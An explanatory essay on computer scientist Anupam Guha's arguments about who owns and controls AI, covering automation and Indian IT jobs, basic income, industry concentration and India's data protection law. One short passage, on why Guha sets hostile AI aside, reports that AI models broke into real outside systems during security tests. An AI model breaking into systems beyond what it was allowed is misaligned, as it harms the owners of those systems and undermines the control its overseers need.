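# Anupam Guha on state and corporate power in AI and data governance

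## Anupam Guha and the terms of the debate

Anupam Guha is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (IIT Bombay), a public university in Mumbai, who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy and the effects of AI on workers. He asks who owns and controls AI systems, while much of the public discussion concerns whether they are accurate, fair or safe. He argues that AI should be a public good and not merely a private resource of companies. Ownership and control are important questions in India, where the government funds and regulates AI and holds very large amounts of data about its citizens.

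### From computer vision to policy

Guha had a technical background before working on policy. As a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, College Park, Guha worked on computational linguistics and computer vision, mainly on coreference, the problem of determining whether two phrases, or a phrase and an image, refer to the same person, thing or event. With colleagues, Guha wrote papers on what readers infer between the panels of a comic, on identifying paintings from written descriptions, and on how relationships between fictional characters change over a story. The last of these won a best paper award at a computational linguistics conference in 2016. Guha also helped build a new coreference dataset, presented in a 2015 paper, and later treated the ownership of such resources as a political question.

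The Maryland page, which Guha last updated in December 2016, gave May 2017 as the likely graduation date. By January 2020 Guha was teaching at IIT Bombay. In *Theory*, gyanl, a design student there, described Guha's course "AI, Data & Policy", which alternated classes on the politics of AI with classes on programming machine learning in Python. The reading list included the Indian government's national AI strategy and a Google paper on AI governance. *Anupam Guha*, a staff page of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, lists Guha as an assistant professor at IIT Bombay's Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies and an associate faculty fellow of the Madras centre.

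In *What am I working on*, Guha lists three research topics: the political economy of AI and its effect on workers, the forces that shape public and academic discussion of AI, and "Digital Taylorism", the use of software to split up, time and supervise work. From 2021 to January 2024, a grant of two million rupees funded a study of AI's impact on Indian labour. Another grant, of 600,000 rupees, funded the project "Trust and Public AI: A Policy Analysis" from August 2023 to July 2024. Guha apparently remained interested in public AI, though the publication list on the same page stops at 2021, before that project began.

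### The essay and its date

Guha states the position most fully in "Labour and Artificial Intelligence: Visions of despair, hope, and liberation", an opinion piece of about a thousand words. gotcha! reposted it on a company website as *Labour and Artificial Intelligence*, without naming the original publisher. The repost's web address contains the date 14 January 2019.

Guha probably wrote the essay in 2017, around the end of the doctorate, and the 2019 date is probably that of the copy. Guha signs it as "with the University of Maryland", and the most recent works it cites are a medical paper of April 2017 and a McKinsey report of the same year. The earlier date affects how one should read the essay's forecasts. Guha describes answering free-form questions in ordinary language as a subject of active research, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it an everyday product, came out only in November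 2022.

Guha begins with the old, repetitive occupations that still employ the most people, then goes through predictions of automation in transport, IT, medicine, law and banking. In the second half, on policy, Guha rejects doing nothing and finds a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) inadequate because it leaves control of production with a few. Guha instead proposes AI as a public good.

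Newsclick's *AI*, a later article by an IT worker and freelancer on an Indian news site, quotes Guha's call for publicly funded research and extends it to data. The freelancer argues that the people whose posts and pictures train AI models are unpaid labourers, and that companies should not be able to keep datasets built from public sources to themselves. Guha's essay does not discuss data ownership.

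### Talks, papers and interviews

Guha gave two talks at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute under the finance ministry in New Delhi, and the abstracts show a change of emphasis. In the first, Guha (2018) argued that without radical economic change AI would destroy a significant share of India's jobs, but that with the right politics it could free Indian labour. A year later, Guha (2019) argued that critics of AI, by concentrating on bias and transparency, neglect "power and ownership" and blame technology for social problems. Guha also planned to examine "the nature of data as property", a premise Guha thought policy relied on without enough scrutiny, according to *Critique of and Alternatives to the Extractive Imagination of AI*, the institute's notice of the 2019 talk.

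Mohla, Bagh and Guha (2024) make the same complaint about bias research in *Thinking beyond Bias*, an academic position paper with no new data. They argue that making datasets fairer will do little for women workers if the industry keeps moving employment onto platforms that pay by the piece. The paper follows their 2021 workshop paper.

The remaining items are interviews and lectures, mostly for a general audience. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-part interview for NewsClick in 2018, Purkayastha and Guha discussed whether one can understand AI's effects without treating it as a political issue. The Quint's *Should We Be Worried About ChatGPT and DALL-E?* is a podcast on the threat to creative workers and on what an Indian AI policy should look like. Guha spoke to the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, about productivity apps that hide exploitation, and joined a panel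 at the Indian School of Business on the future of workers. A Bangla podcast, The Coffee House Experience, covered AI, labour and public policy. Two winter-school lectures in Bangalore covered the weakness of "ethics" as a framework for governing AI and a materialist alternative that starts from labour and economic rights.

### What an AI service needs

The question of who controls AI has several parts. A chatbot or translation service depends on data, human labelling, compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres) and a trained model, each of which may have a different owner.

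The developer collects examples, such as text, images or recordings, and people then label many of them. Article 14's *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour* describes labelling as identifying raw items, sorting them into categories and adding information that gives a model context to learn from. Language models learn first from unlabelled text, by predicting the next word, and people then write sample answers and rate the output. During training, chips run through the examples and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the results fit. The saved weights are the trained model, and chips run each user request through them.

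Whoever pays to gather data usually ends up controlling it, and that may not be the people it came from. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* reports on Egolab, a startup whose recording headgear Indian factory employees were trying out. Around the same time, Egolab was bought by another startup, which is registered in the US state of Delaware and claims to have the largest collection of first-person recordings in history. A state agency can also hold data, as can a community that shares it under common rules, an arrangement known as a data commons.

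Whoever pays for data labels normally owns them. Mohla and colleagues call labelling the largest and most often overlooked part of what machine learning needs, and describe scattered workers who do it for piece wages. Some of this work takes place inside ordinary firms. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024), in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, followed the data team of an Indian startup and found that its relations with the "core" technical team helped to hide the human labour in the product. BehanBox says in *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) that employers treat the work as routine, entry-level IT and pay accordingly.

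The chips and the model may each belong to a cloud company, a government or a university. IIT Bombay, for instance, has launched BharatGen. *IIT Bombay Launches BharatGen* (Gowri L, 2026) describes it as a platform for 22 Indian languages, with models for speech recognition, text-to-speech and reading documents.

Accounts of what India needs for AI tend to leave out the workers who label data. Joy, in *The Political Economy of AI in India*, lists computing power, datasets and models as the new means of production. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that wants India to compete at the frontier of research, asks for infrastructure, top researchers and India-specific datasets. This omission matters because a policy that makes only the chips public would leave the terms of labelling work unchanged.

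### Is AI a public good?

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. Flood protection is non-rival because every resident of a town enjoys all of it, whereas the amounts of bread they eat can't add up to more than the town has.

Whether an AI model is a public good depends partly on how its owner releases it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and still keep the original, so it is non-rival. The owner can exclude people from it by keeping it on private servers. Once the owner posts it for download, exclusion becomes very hard, and the file comes close to being a public good in the strict sense.

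A hosted AI service, however, is excludable and, at busy times, rival. The operator can require an account, ration requests or charge for them. Each reply also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this type needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so a 500-fragment reply takes some 70 trillion operations. When demand nears capacity, processor time used for one person is unavailable to another.

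Data, like the model file, is easy to copy and is excludable as long as its holder doesn't share it. A labeller's time is fully rival, since an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another.

Publishing a model therefore does not make the service a public good, because somebody still has to pay for the chips. The white paper *Public AI* allows for this. It calls for investment in public goods at each layer of the "stack", from hardware and data up to applications, in public utilities that combine the layers, and in new kinds of public goods that would bring breakthroughs to everyone.

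Guha uses "public good" more loosely, for AI that the public funds and directs in its own interest. AI services don't have to pass the economist's tests to fit this use, since railways fail them too and many states run railways. But people in the Indian debate mix up these two senses with a third, which is simply a benefit to society. BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026) seems to use this third sense when it denies that the spread of AI is "an intrinsic public good".

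### Funding, ownership and access

"Public AI" is just as ambiguous. It can mean public funding, where public money pays for some or all of a system; public ownership, where the state or another public body owns and controls it; or open access, where anyone may use it, whoever owns it. A system can be public in one of these senses without being public in the others.

| Case | Who pays | Who owns it | Who can use it |
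|---|---|---|---|
| Company data centre with a state subsidy | Company and public | Company | Paying customers |
| Government supercomputer reserved for ministries | Public | State | Ministries |
| Company model posted for free download | Company | Company | Anyone, within the licence |
| Public university's model posted for free download | Public | University | Anyone, within the licence |

Indian policy has moved between these arrangements. *AI governance in India* (2024), a study of the recent history, finds measures ranging from public infrastructure for market-led AI production to the nationalisation of datasets. The AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* describes an effort to get big cloud companies to build more data centres in the country, in the name of self-reliance. The companies would still own these centres.

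Guha is explicit about funding and about wanting democratic control. The essay does not specify who would own the chips or the models, or whether everyone could use them.

### The Indian bodies involved

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes policy for the digital sector. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and drafted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act), which governs what companies and the state may do with data about identifiable people.

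NITI Aayog is the government's think tank, which replaced the Planning Commission in 2015. It advises but does not legislate. It wrote the national AI strategy on Guha's reading list, which has the slogan "AI for All". It has since expressed a concern close to Guha's. According to Down To Earth's *India's challenging AI predicament*, NITI Aayog warned in a report that AI could eliminate 2.7 million jobs in technology services by 2031 unless the government acts urgently.

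The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and the cabinet on science and technology, and the adviser's office coordinates work that involves several ministries, including on AI.

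## How private ownership of AI concentrates power

### From lost jobs to rented assets

Guha's essay connects automation to the power of owners, starting with the range of work that AI can do. In the copy that gotcha! posted, Guha writes that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can cheaply replace "mental, creative, and intuitive human labour". Guha expects AI to enter nursing and the arts too, and thinks the industry watchers who were advising workers to retrain in social skills, which they thought machines could not copy, are wrong.

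Guha then argues that too few new jobs will follow. In US census figures since the 1900s, the largest occupations are still old ones such as driver, cashier and janitor, even after electricity and computers. In India, half the working population farms. AI threatens this kind of repetitive work, and Guha sees no precedent for new occupations absorbing so many people. The precedent may be better than Guha allows, since the Carnegie Endowment says in a paper on AI and labour that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Both claims can be true, because many small new professions can together employ more people than a few large old ones. But those new professions had almost eighty years to grow, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that AI may greatly speed up the change.

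Once machines do most of the work, production needs capital (the machines, the software and the money to buy them) and very little labour. The few companies that own AI-run assets then rent them to everyone else. Guha describes this as Uber's model extended from cars to everything, and he borrows the futurists' term "neo-feudalism" for the result. In the extreme case, much of the working population becomes irrelevant to the economy and falls into poverty.

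The comparison with feudalism is loose. Medieval lords needed peasants to work their land, which gave the peasants some leverage, but people whose labour nobody needs have none. Uber doesn't quite fit either, because its drivers have mostly supplied both the car and the work.

The last step also depends on the premise that few people own the machines. If every household held an equal share in them, production without labour would give everyone an income from capital. Ownership could also become concentrated while most people kept their jobs. Evidence against the job forecasts therefore doesn't settle whether ownership will become concentrated.

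Guha's later work puts less emphasis on AI making workers unnecessary. Mohla and colleagues still expect AI to depress middle incomes and eliminate some job categories, and they complain that few researchers study whether enough new jobs will appear. But the labelling work they describe still needs many people, and platforms divide it into small tasks so that any worker is easy to replace. Some translators have lost bargaining power even though companies still need them. Newsclick reports that companies now pay them a much lower rate to correct AI output, although they often have to rewrite whole sentences.

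Employers can also use AI to control the workers they keep. In an interview reported in The Leaflet's *How does AI-surveillance at the workplace affect workers?*, Guha called digital monitoring "an arbitrary terror mechanism" that has nothing to do with scientific management. He said only "political logic", meaning regulation and laws, could defeat the market logic behind it. The India Forum (2026) predicts that the workforce will split, with experienced people using AI to earn more while many young workers drift into gig work. That economy would be very unequal but would still need a lot of labour.

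### The objection to basic income

When Guha wrote, technology leaders were promoting universal basic income as a cure for mass unemployment. Guha objects that basic income "in a trivial form" leaves control of production with "an ever-decreasing few".

An invented economy makes the point clearer. It produces goods worth 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners 40 in profits. Automation cuts wages to 20 and raises profits to 80. The government then taxes profits by 40 and pays the money to households as a basic income. (The owners are so few that their own share of the payment is negligible.)

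| | Before automation | After automation | With the tax and basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Basic income | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total for households | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Profits after tax | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Everyone's income is back to its original level, but two-thirds of what households receive now depends on a political decision that the next parliament can reverse. Workers also have less to bargain with, because a strike now stops much less production. The owners still decide what to produce, what to charge and which machines to buy.

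One can reply that a tax of this size is a form of public power over owners. A state that can take half of all profits can also set conditions, such as a lower rate for firms that keep their staff. The essay does not consider this reply, which I think weakens the objection but does not fully answer it.

The state has to keep collecting the tax from companies that can lobby against it or move their profits abroad. India would find this harder than the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are foreign.

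Guha mentions funding a basic income through a heavy tax on automation, which Bill Gates had suggested, or through income from public wealth such as land or oil. If the public owned half the machines in the example, it would receive the same 40, but as an owner, and would also have a say in production. Guha's objection is therefore strongest against a basic income funded only by taxes.

Guha also objects that basic income reduces most people to consumers with no chance of social mobility, and that it does nothing about "pseudo-scarcity", the shortages that markets create when AI could produce plenty. The example holds output at 100, so it leaves out this plenty. Automation would normally raise output, but if wages stayed at a fifth of the total, output would have to triple before wages returned to 60.

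### What happened to the job forecasts

Guha's essay reports a 2017 McKinsey forecast that half of the Indian IT workforce would become "irrelevant" in four years. Business Insider India's *Majority of workforce in IT services firms will become irrelevant* has nearly the same wording but gives a period of three to four years. According to Scroll's *65% of IT employees not trainable in new technologies*, however, McKinsey said that half the workforce risked becoming irrelevant if companies did not invest in training, a condition Guha leaves out.

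In an earlier McKinsey survey, technology executives expected the skills of 50 to 70 per cent of their staff to be irrelevant by 2020, according to *Digital will render 70% of your current workforce irrelevant* (2016) from Nasscom, the industry's trade body. They also thought retraining would keep 50 to 70 per cent of staff relevant.

Employment then grew by about half. Nasscom's *Jobs and Skills* counts 3.9 million employees in the 2017 financial year, and Outlook Business gives Nasscom's estimate for the year to March 2026 as 5.95 million. Guha's version of the forecast was plainly wrong. McKinsey's conditional version is harder to judge because companies did retrain people. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) says that more than two million have had training in AI. Firstpost's *IT jobs in India seen declining 14%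 by 2021* carried another forecast from the same period that was too gloomy.

Nasscom made a less dramatic prediction in 2016 that proved more accurate. It noted that the industry had added about 3 million people to reach its first $100 billion of yearly revenue, and expected it to need far fewer for the next $100 billion. Yearly revenue has since grown by another $215 billion, to an estimated $315 billion, with only about 3 million more people. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and AI can't explain the years before companies used it widely. In the latest year revenue still grew faster than headcount, by 6.1 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent, which Nasscom's president called a "non-linearity", according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*.

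This supports a weak form of Guha's argument, in which employment grows but each dollar of revenue needs less labour. Owners do not seem to be taking all the gain. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that AI helped the big firms protect their profits between July and September. But the operating margin of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, stayed at 24 per cent.

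Recent reports on hiring in Indian IT are mixed. The top five firms added 16,055 people in the six months to September, according to Das (2026) in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*. They had added only 3,097 in the same period a year earlier, largely because TCS was laying off nearly 20,000. New graduates made up 60 to 65 per cent of the net hires, which does not fit the expectation that entry-level work will vanish first. But an analyst whom Das quotes sees no revival in demand. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports a 3 per cent fall in headcount, using data from the staffing firm Xpheno. That figure seems to cover IT and engineering departments, which may be why it differs. The rating agency Crisil expects little growth in headcount this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G (2026) in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*.

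Guha also predicted that machines able to answer free-form questions would "dramatically change the service sector", and call centres are one test of this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* says that major US companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home. But employment in the Philippine call-centre industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, although ChatGPT was available for only the last three of those years.

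Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI makes labour easier to trade between countries because it lowers the language barrier. If so, AI can eliminate a job in Ohio and create one in Manila, though the new job may last only until AI can do it too.

Most of the essay's other figures are hard to test cleanly. Deloitte's estimate that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk covers two decades from 2016. McKinsey's percentages for the United States, such as 75 per cent for food services, measure the potential for automation, which employers may not use if people are cheaper. Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy, told the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) that in the United States there was "no evidence of economy-wide AI-driven job displacement so far".

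Economists who reject Guha's second step can cite history. In a 2023 discussion in The Hindu, Ajay Shah of O.P. Jindal Global University recalled India's million or more long-distance telephone booths, each of which employed one or two people. Mobile phones wiped out the booths, productivity rose and people found other work. The example is fair evidence that people who lose jobs to technology can find new ones, but Guha claims that AI, unlike mobile phones, could often do those new jobs too.

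### How concentrated the industry is

Few organisations can afford to compete at the front of the AI industry. The AI Now Institute, in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, says that OpenAI lost $5 billion in a year and that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, burned through $5.6 billion. Investors were willing to fund this spending, and in March 2025 they valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, roughly the yearly revenue of the Indian tech industry.

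The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents-II* (2021) argues that deep learning, which needs huge amounts of data and computing power, let Amazon, Facebook and Google build on their existing monopolies. The AI Now Institute adds that newer AI companies depend on established ones. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. A cloud company can therefore profit from a rival's success by investing in it and renting it chips.

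Shah was not worried, because he counted Google, Meta, the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI, and "at least five or 10 others", and argued that fast technical change creates its own checks and balances. His example was search, where Google had seemed unbeatable a year earlier, before ChatGPT reopened the market. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation replied that the big firms' advantages in computing, data and geopolitics might make them even more dominant.

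Events since then give Shah some support. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (October 2026) announced that a Google model had taken the lead in its overall ranking. Less than three weeks later, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked an OpenAI model second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, a company that did not exist when Guha wrote the essay.

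Open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download, also limit what the leading companies can charge. The best are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public models. The true gap is wider, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. A university or ministry that can accept the delay doesn't have to rent a model from an American company, though it still needs chips to run an open-weight one.

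Competition answers part of Guha's case, because customers who can switch between several companies do not face the "monopolies" he writes of. But he also asks whether AI-led production will be "democratically controlled, or driven by corporate shareholders", and competing companies answer to shareholders just as a monopoly does. Competition may also speed up automation, since a firm has to cut labour costs when its rivals do. Shah himself said that Indians were "spectators" in the contest between Microsoft and Google. They may benefit from lower prices, but they have no part in directing that contest.

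The companies' position may be less secure than their valuations suggest. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called their power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". The need to survive losses of $5 billion a year keeps poorer rivals out, but such losses could also ruin a company if its investors stop funding it. Its failure might not spread ownership more widely, because the most likely buyers of its assets would be other rich companies.

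### Why Guha sets hostile AI aside

Guha regards machines that turn on people, or that follow instructions so literally that they endanger human existence, as science fiction and "interesting thought-experiments" rather than as dangers. Guha's reason is that AI already exists and needs well-crafted policy now.

Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Breaking into a computer is much less serious than threatening human existence, but these models exist, so Guha's reason for ignoring imagined models does not apply to them. Changing the owner would not remove the problem, because a public body running the same models would also have to keep them under control.

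## India's data law and the control of data

Since 2023 India has had a law on who may use personal data, which AI developers need in large amounts, but it has no law on who may own an AI model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an official estimate that the digital economy made up 11.74 per cent of India's national income in 2022–23 and employed 14.67 million people. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) carries some 85 per cent of the country's digital payments. It processed about 241.6 billion transactions in the financial year 2025–26, each of which left a record of who paid whom.

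### Guha on the data bills

In the discussion of workplace surveillance that The Leaflet reported, Guha complained of an "absolute policy vacuum", saying that India had no law on facial recognition or on how far an employer could monitor staff. The government was trying to pass a data protection bill, but Guha called it "extremely controversial" and said that its final draft was weaker than the one proposed by an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge.

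Guha also said that nobody should use AI for policing, judging or making policy, because these should not depend on arbitrary processes. Mohla and colleagues, including Guha, similarly complain that AI tools are taking on roles in policing and government "without significant democratic scrutiny", although machine learning mostly repeats the decisions in its training data. In his essay, Guha worries mainly about companies. These remarks extend his question about control to the state.

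Guha made these remarks before the DPDP Act, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the Act or its rules. One can still ask, as he does, who gains control under it.

### From the privacy judgment to the Act

In August 2017 the Supreme Court held in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* that privacy is a fundamental right. *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions the state must meet to restrict this right: a law, a legitimate aim and proportionality. Suppose the police want the phone locations of everyone in a city in order to find one thief. A statute might authorise this, and catching thieves is a legitimate aim, but tracking millions of people to find one would probably be disproportionate.

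The Srikrishna committee's draft bill of 2018 followed the judgment closely. It allowed security agencies to be exempted from the usual duties only under a law made by parliament, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate. The government's bill of 2019 instead allowed ministers to exempt any agency by order, which may be the weakening that Guha had in mind. Sinha and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, objected that an executive notification cannot take away a fundamental right.

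The government withdrew that bill in August 2022 and published a much shorter draft in November. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and the rules followed in November 2025 with a three-stage timetable.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Data Protection Board, and a change to the Right to Information Act |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
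| May 2027 | Duties on consent, notice and security; people's rights over their data; fines; exemptions; the government's power to demand information |

Under this timetable, a company that trains a model in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the Act's consent duties. The change to the Right to Information Act, which citizens use to obtain government records, took effect immediately. Officials could previously withhold certain personal information unless a larger public interest justified disclosure. The exemption now covers all personal information and no longer includes that condition. The government replies that another section of the same law still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm.

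### Who decides under the Act

A data fiduciary, the Act's name for whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, normally needs consent. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, the consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can offer medical advice without them.

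People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the fiduciary must then normally erase the data. But deleting a record from a dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and the Act has no rule on whether the developer must retrain the model.

Several "legitimate uses" need no consent. A state body can use personal data to provide a benefit or licence if the person previously consented, or if the data is already in an approved government database. Employers can process data "for the purposes of employment" or to protect themselves from losses, such as those caused by corporate espionage. This exception could cover much of the monitoring that Guha objects to. The rights to see, correct and erase data depend on consent, so a worker whose employer relies on the exception doesn't have them. In *Rights Concerns Ignored in Data Law*, IT for Change, a Bengaluru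 organisation that works on technology and social justice, asks for sector-by-sector rules on where and why employers need to process data without consent. It fears that data law will otherwise give employers one more means of control.

The central government can also exempt a state agency from the whole Act, on grounds that include national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The section does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate. The Puttaswamy test still applies, since parliament cannot repeal a fundamental right by ordinary legislation. But a person has to know about the surveillance to challenge it in court, and the Act does not require an exempt agency to tell anyone.

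Companies can also get exemptions. The government can exempt chosen fiduciaries, including startups, from several duties, such as giving notice, erasing data and showing people the data held about them. During the Act's first five years, it can also suspend any provision for any fiduciary for a set period. A ministry could therefore decide which AI companies to exempt and for how long.

The government appoints the chair and members of the Data Protection Board, which hears complaints against both companies and government bodies. Their terms last two years and are renewable, so members who want to stay depend on a government they may have to judge. The Board can fine a fiduciary up to 2.5 billion rupees (less than 30 million dollars). The fines go to the treasury, and the Act abolishes an older right to compensation from companies that are careless with sensitive data.

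Hendrix (2023) notes in *Assessing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Bill* that the government also gains powers to request information from companies and to order blocking. It can demand information from any fiduciary for the purposes of the Act, and can forbid the company to tell the person concerned where national security is at stake. It can order blocking only after the Board has fined the company at least twice and advised that blocking would serve the public.

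### Data that people have made public

The Act does not apply to personal data that the person has made public, or that somebody else has a legal duty to publish. The statute's example is a blogger who puts her own details on social media. The Act does not stop an AI developer from collecting her posts without asking her, though copyright law may.

The exclusion depends on who published the data, which a program that copies millions of pages usually can't determine. If the blogger's friend posts about the blogger's illness, the exclusion does not cover the post, even though it is just as visible. *Scraping public data in India*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes a team that wants its system to work across Indian languages and needs parliamentary transcripts, archival broadcasts and recorded lectures in regional languages. All of these are on the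 open web, but reusing them can still raise compliance questions. For example, a university may have posted a lecture recording in which a student gives a name while asking a question.

A separate exemption for research might help such a team, since it covers work that meets official standards and does not lead to a decision about a particular person. It is unclear whether the exemption extends to a company training a commercial model. Large companies can pay lawyers to work through this kind of doubt, but a university group may not be able to.

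### Does the Act favour both the state and business?

The critics think privacy has lost ground to both. IT for Change's *Submission to the Public Consultation on the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022) objects that the new draft dropped the 2019 version's basis in the fundamental right to privacy. It says the draft instead makes protection a contractual obligation of the data fiduciary, which "implicitly embraces a propertarian framework". If privacy is something people own, they can trade it away by accepting an app's terms. A fundamental right rules out some of these trades, which matters most to people who have little choice about accepting.

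The state and companies can also strengthen each other. Companies collect far more data about daily life than officials could, and the government can demand some of it. A company that hopes for an exemption has a reason to cooperate.

Burman (2022) defended the 2022 draft as pragmatic in *Resisting the Leviathan*, a commentary for Carnegie India, the Carnegie Endowment's centre in New Delhi. Burman thought the draft balanced privacy and the economic use of data better than its predecessor. There is evidence that the economic use of data can help poor people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a 2024 study by Alok and colleagues, who used records of all consumer loans to trace the effect of UPI. As UPI spread, lending rose to people the formal system had not served, and financial technology firms lent many times more to first-time borrowers without a rise in defaults.

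Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who took the bill through parliament, defended the exemptions by asking whether officials should have to seek consent during a natural disaster or a police investigation. But the Act has separate clauses for both situations, so neither justifies placing an entire agency outside the law.

The critics therefore have a better case about the state than about business. Companies will have more duties in 2027 than they had before the Act, even if the largest can afford the fines. The government writes the rules, grants the exemptions and appoints the Board, and it can remove its own agencies from the Board's jurisdiction.

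### Four ways to treat data

The Act deals with personal data and does not settle who should benefit from data in general. In the 2019 seminar notice, Guha objected to the current view of AI as "accelerant and property and not much else". There are at least three alternatives to treating data as a company's property.

A city's ride-hailing records, for example, show each trip's route, start and end times, fare, driver and passenger. The ride-hailing company can train a model on these records to predict demand and set fares, and the city could use them to plan bus routes.

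| Data as | Who may use the records | Who is paid | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's asset | The company and its customers | The company | The company; drivers and passengers only by leaving |
| Protected information | Whoever has consent or a legal exception | Nobody, for the data itself | Each driver and passenger, outside the exceptions |
| A community's commons | Anyone who meets the common rules | Perhaps the company, for its costs | The community, through whoever represents it |
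| Unpaid labour | Whoever pays or meets the workers' terms | Drivers, and perhaps passengers | Drivers, effectively only if they act together |

If the records are the company's asset, it can keep them secret or sell access to them. The company paid for the app and the servers, but drivers have little say over records of their own working day. IT for Change found that Ola Cabs, an Indian ride-hailing company, had a privacy policy in India that applied to customers but not drivers, while its British policy applied to both.

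The case for treating the records as protected information starts with the people they describe. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research and advocacy group, argues that data is more an extension of our bodies than a resource that is "simply out there". On this view, taking someone's location history is closer to following them than to mining coal. The DPDP Act provides some of this protection. A platform that insists its drivers are not employees would find it hard to use the Act's employment exception, and would need their consent.

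Individual control of trip data is awkward because each trip involves two people. If a passenger has a trip erased, the driver may lose the proof of a fare. The Act also stops applying once the company has removed everything that identifies anyone. Removing names is not enough, because a trip every morning from the same house to the same office can identify the passenger.

A commons would allow the city, a university or a rival app to use the records on agreed terms. But somebody has to define the community, and its members may disagree. Passengers might want the data used to lower fares, which drivers would oppose.

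If making the records is labour, drivers should be paid for them as well as for driving. The sums might be small. Suppose the city has 100,000 trips a day and the company earns 10 million rupees a year from the data, or about 0.27 rupees a trip. A driver who makes 3,000 trips a year would then receive some 820 rupees, even if the company gave drivers all of that income. Drivers would probably gain more from bargaining as a group over how the company uses the data, for instance to set their pay, than from a price per record. One driver who withholds data hardly changes the model, but all of them together could stop it from being built.

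Guha does not choose among these in his published remarks. Mohla and colleagues say that companies try to play down how far producing data counts as "work", but they mean people who do small paid tasks on platforms, whereas drivers' trip records are a by-product of another job. In its own description of *Future of Labour Post COVID-19*, a podcast episode with Guha as its guest, Cyber Democracy asks who owns the data platforms collect from workers and whether that data will help to replace them.

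### The plan for a data commons

The Indian government considered a version of the commons. In 2019 the IT ministry appointed a committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, to propose rules for non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone. The committee argued in 2020 that communities have rights in data about them. Under its proposal, a trustee, which could be a government body or a non-profit, could require companies to supply data for "high-value datasets" that serve the public. An early draft also provided for businesses to share data with each other for economic purposes, but the committee largely dropped this in its revision that December.

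For the ride-hailing company, this could mean giving a trustee the number of pickups in each district for each hour of the day. The city could then plan its buses, and a new taxi firm could see where demand was high. The company would keep its software and its prediction model.

IT for Change supported community rights in data, and Parminder Jeet Singh, its director at the time, sat on the committee. IT for Change researchers still argue, in BehanBox, that data and AI are "two sides of the innovation coin" and that a fair AI economy needs redistribution between countries. If a few firms keep the data, others cannot build competing systems even when they have the skills.

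The Internet Democracy Project's *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data* objects that the committee treated data mainly as an economic resource, as the 2019 bill and other government documents had done. The paper argues that this would further surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from close observation of people. The pickup counts come from records of individual journeys, so somebody has to track those journeys. If public bodies come to rely on the counts, they have a reason to want the tracking to continue.

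Carnegie India objected from a business perspective that compulsory sharing was a form of expropriation. A firm that must hand over data it paid to collect may collect less of it. This worry is serious for a company that pays for a detailed survey of soil quality to sell the results, but weaker for trip records, because a ride-hailing company has to produce them to match drivers with passengers and charge passengers.

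Another difficulty is that the community's trustee may be a ministry. A 2019 draft e-commerce policy compared data to national resources such as coal. By then, the road transport ministry had earned about 650 million rupees by selling access to vehicle and driving-licence records. The people in the records received no share of the money and could not refuse, just as if a company had owned the records. The ministry scrapped its policy of selling access in 2020 over privacy concerns.

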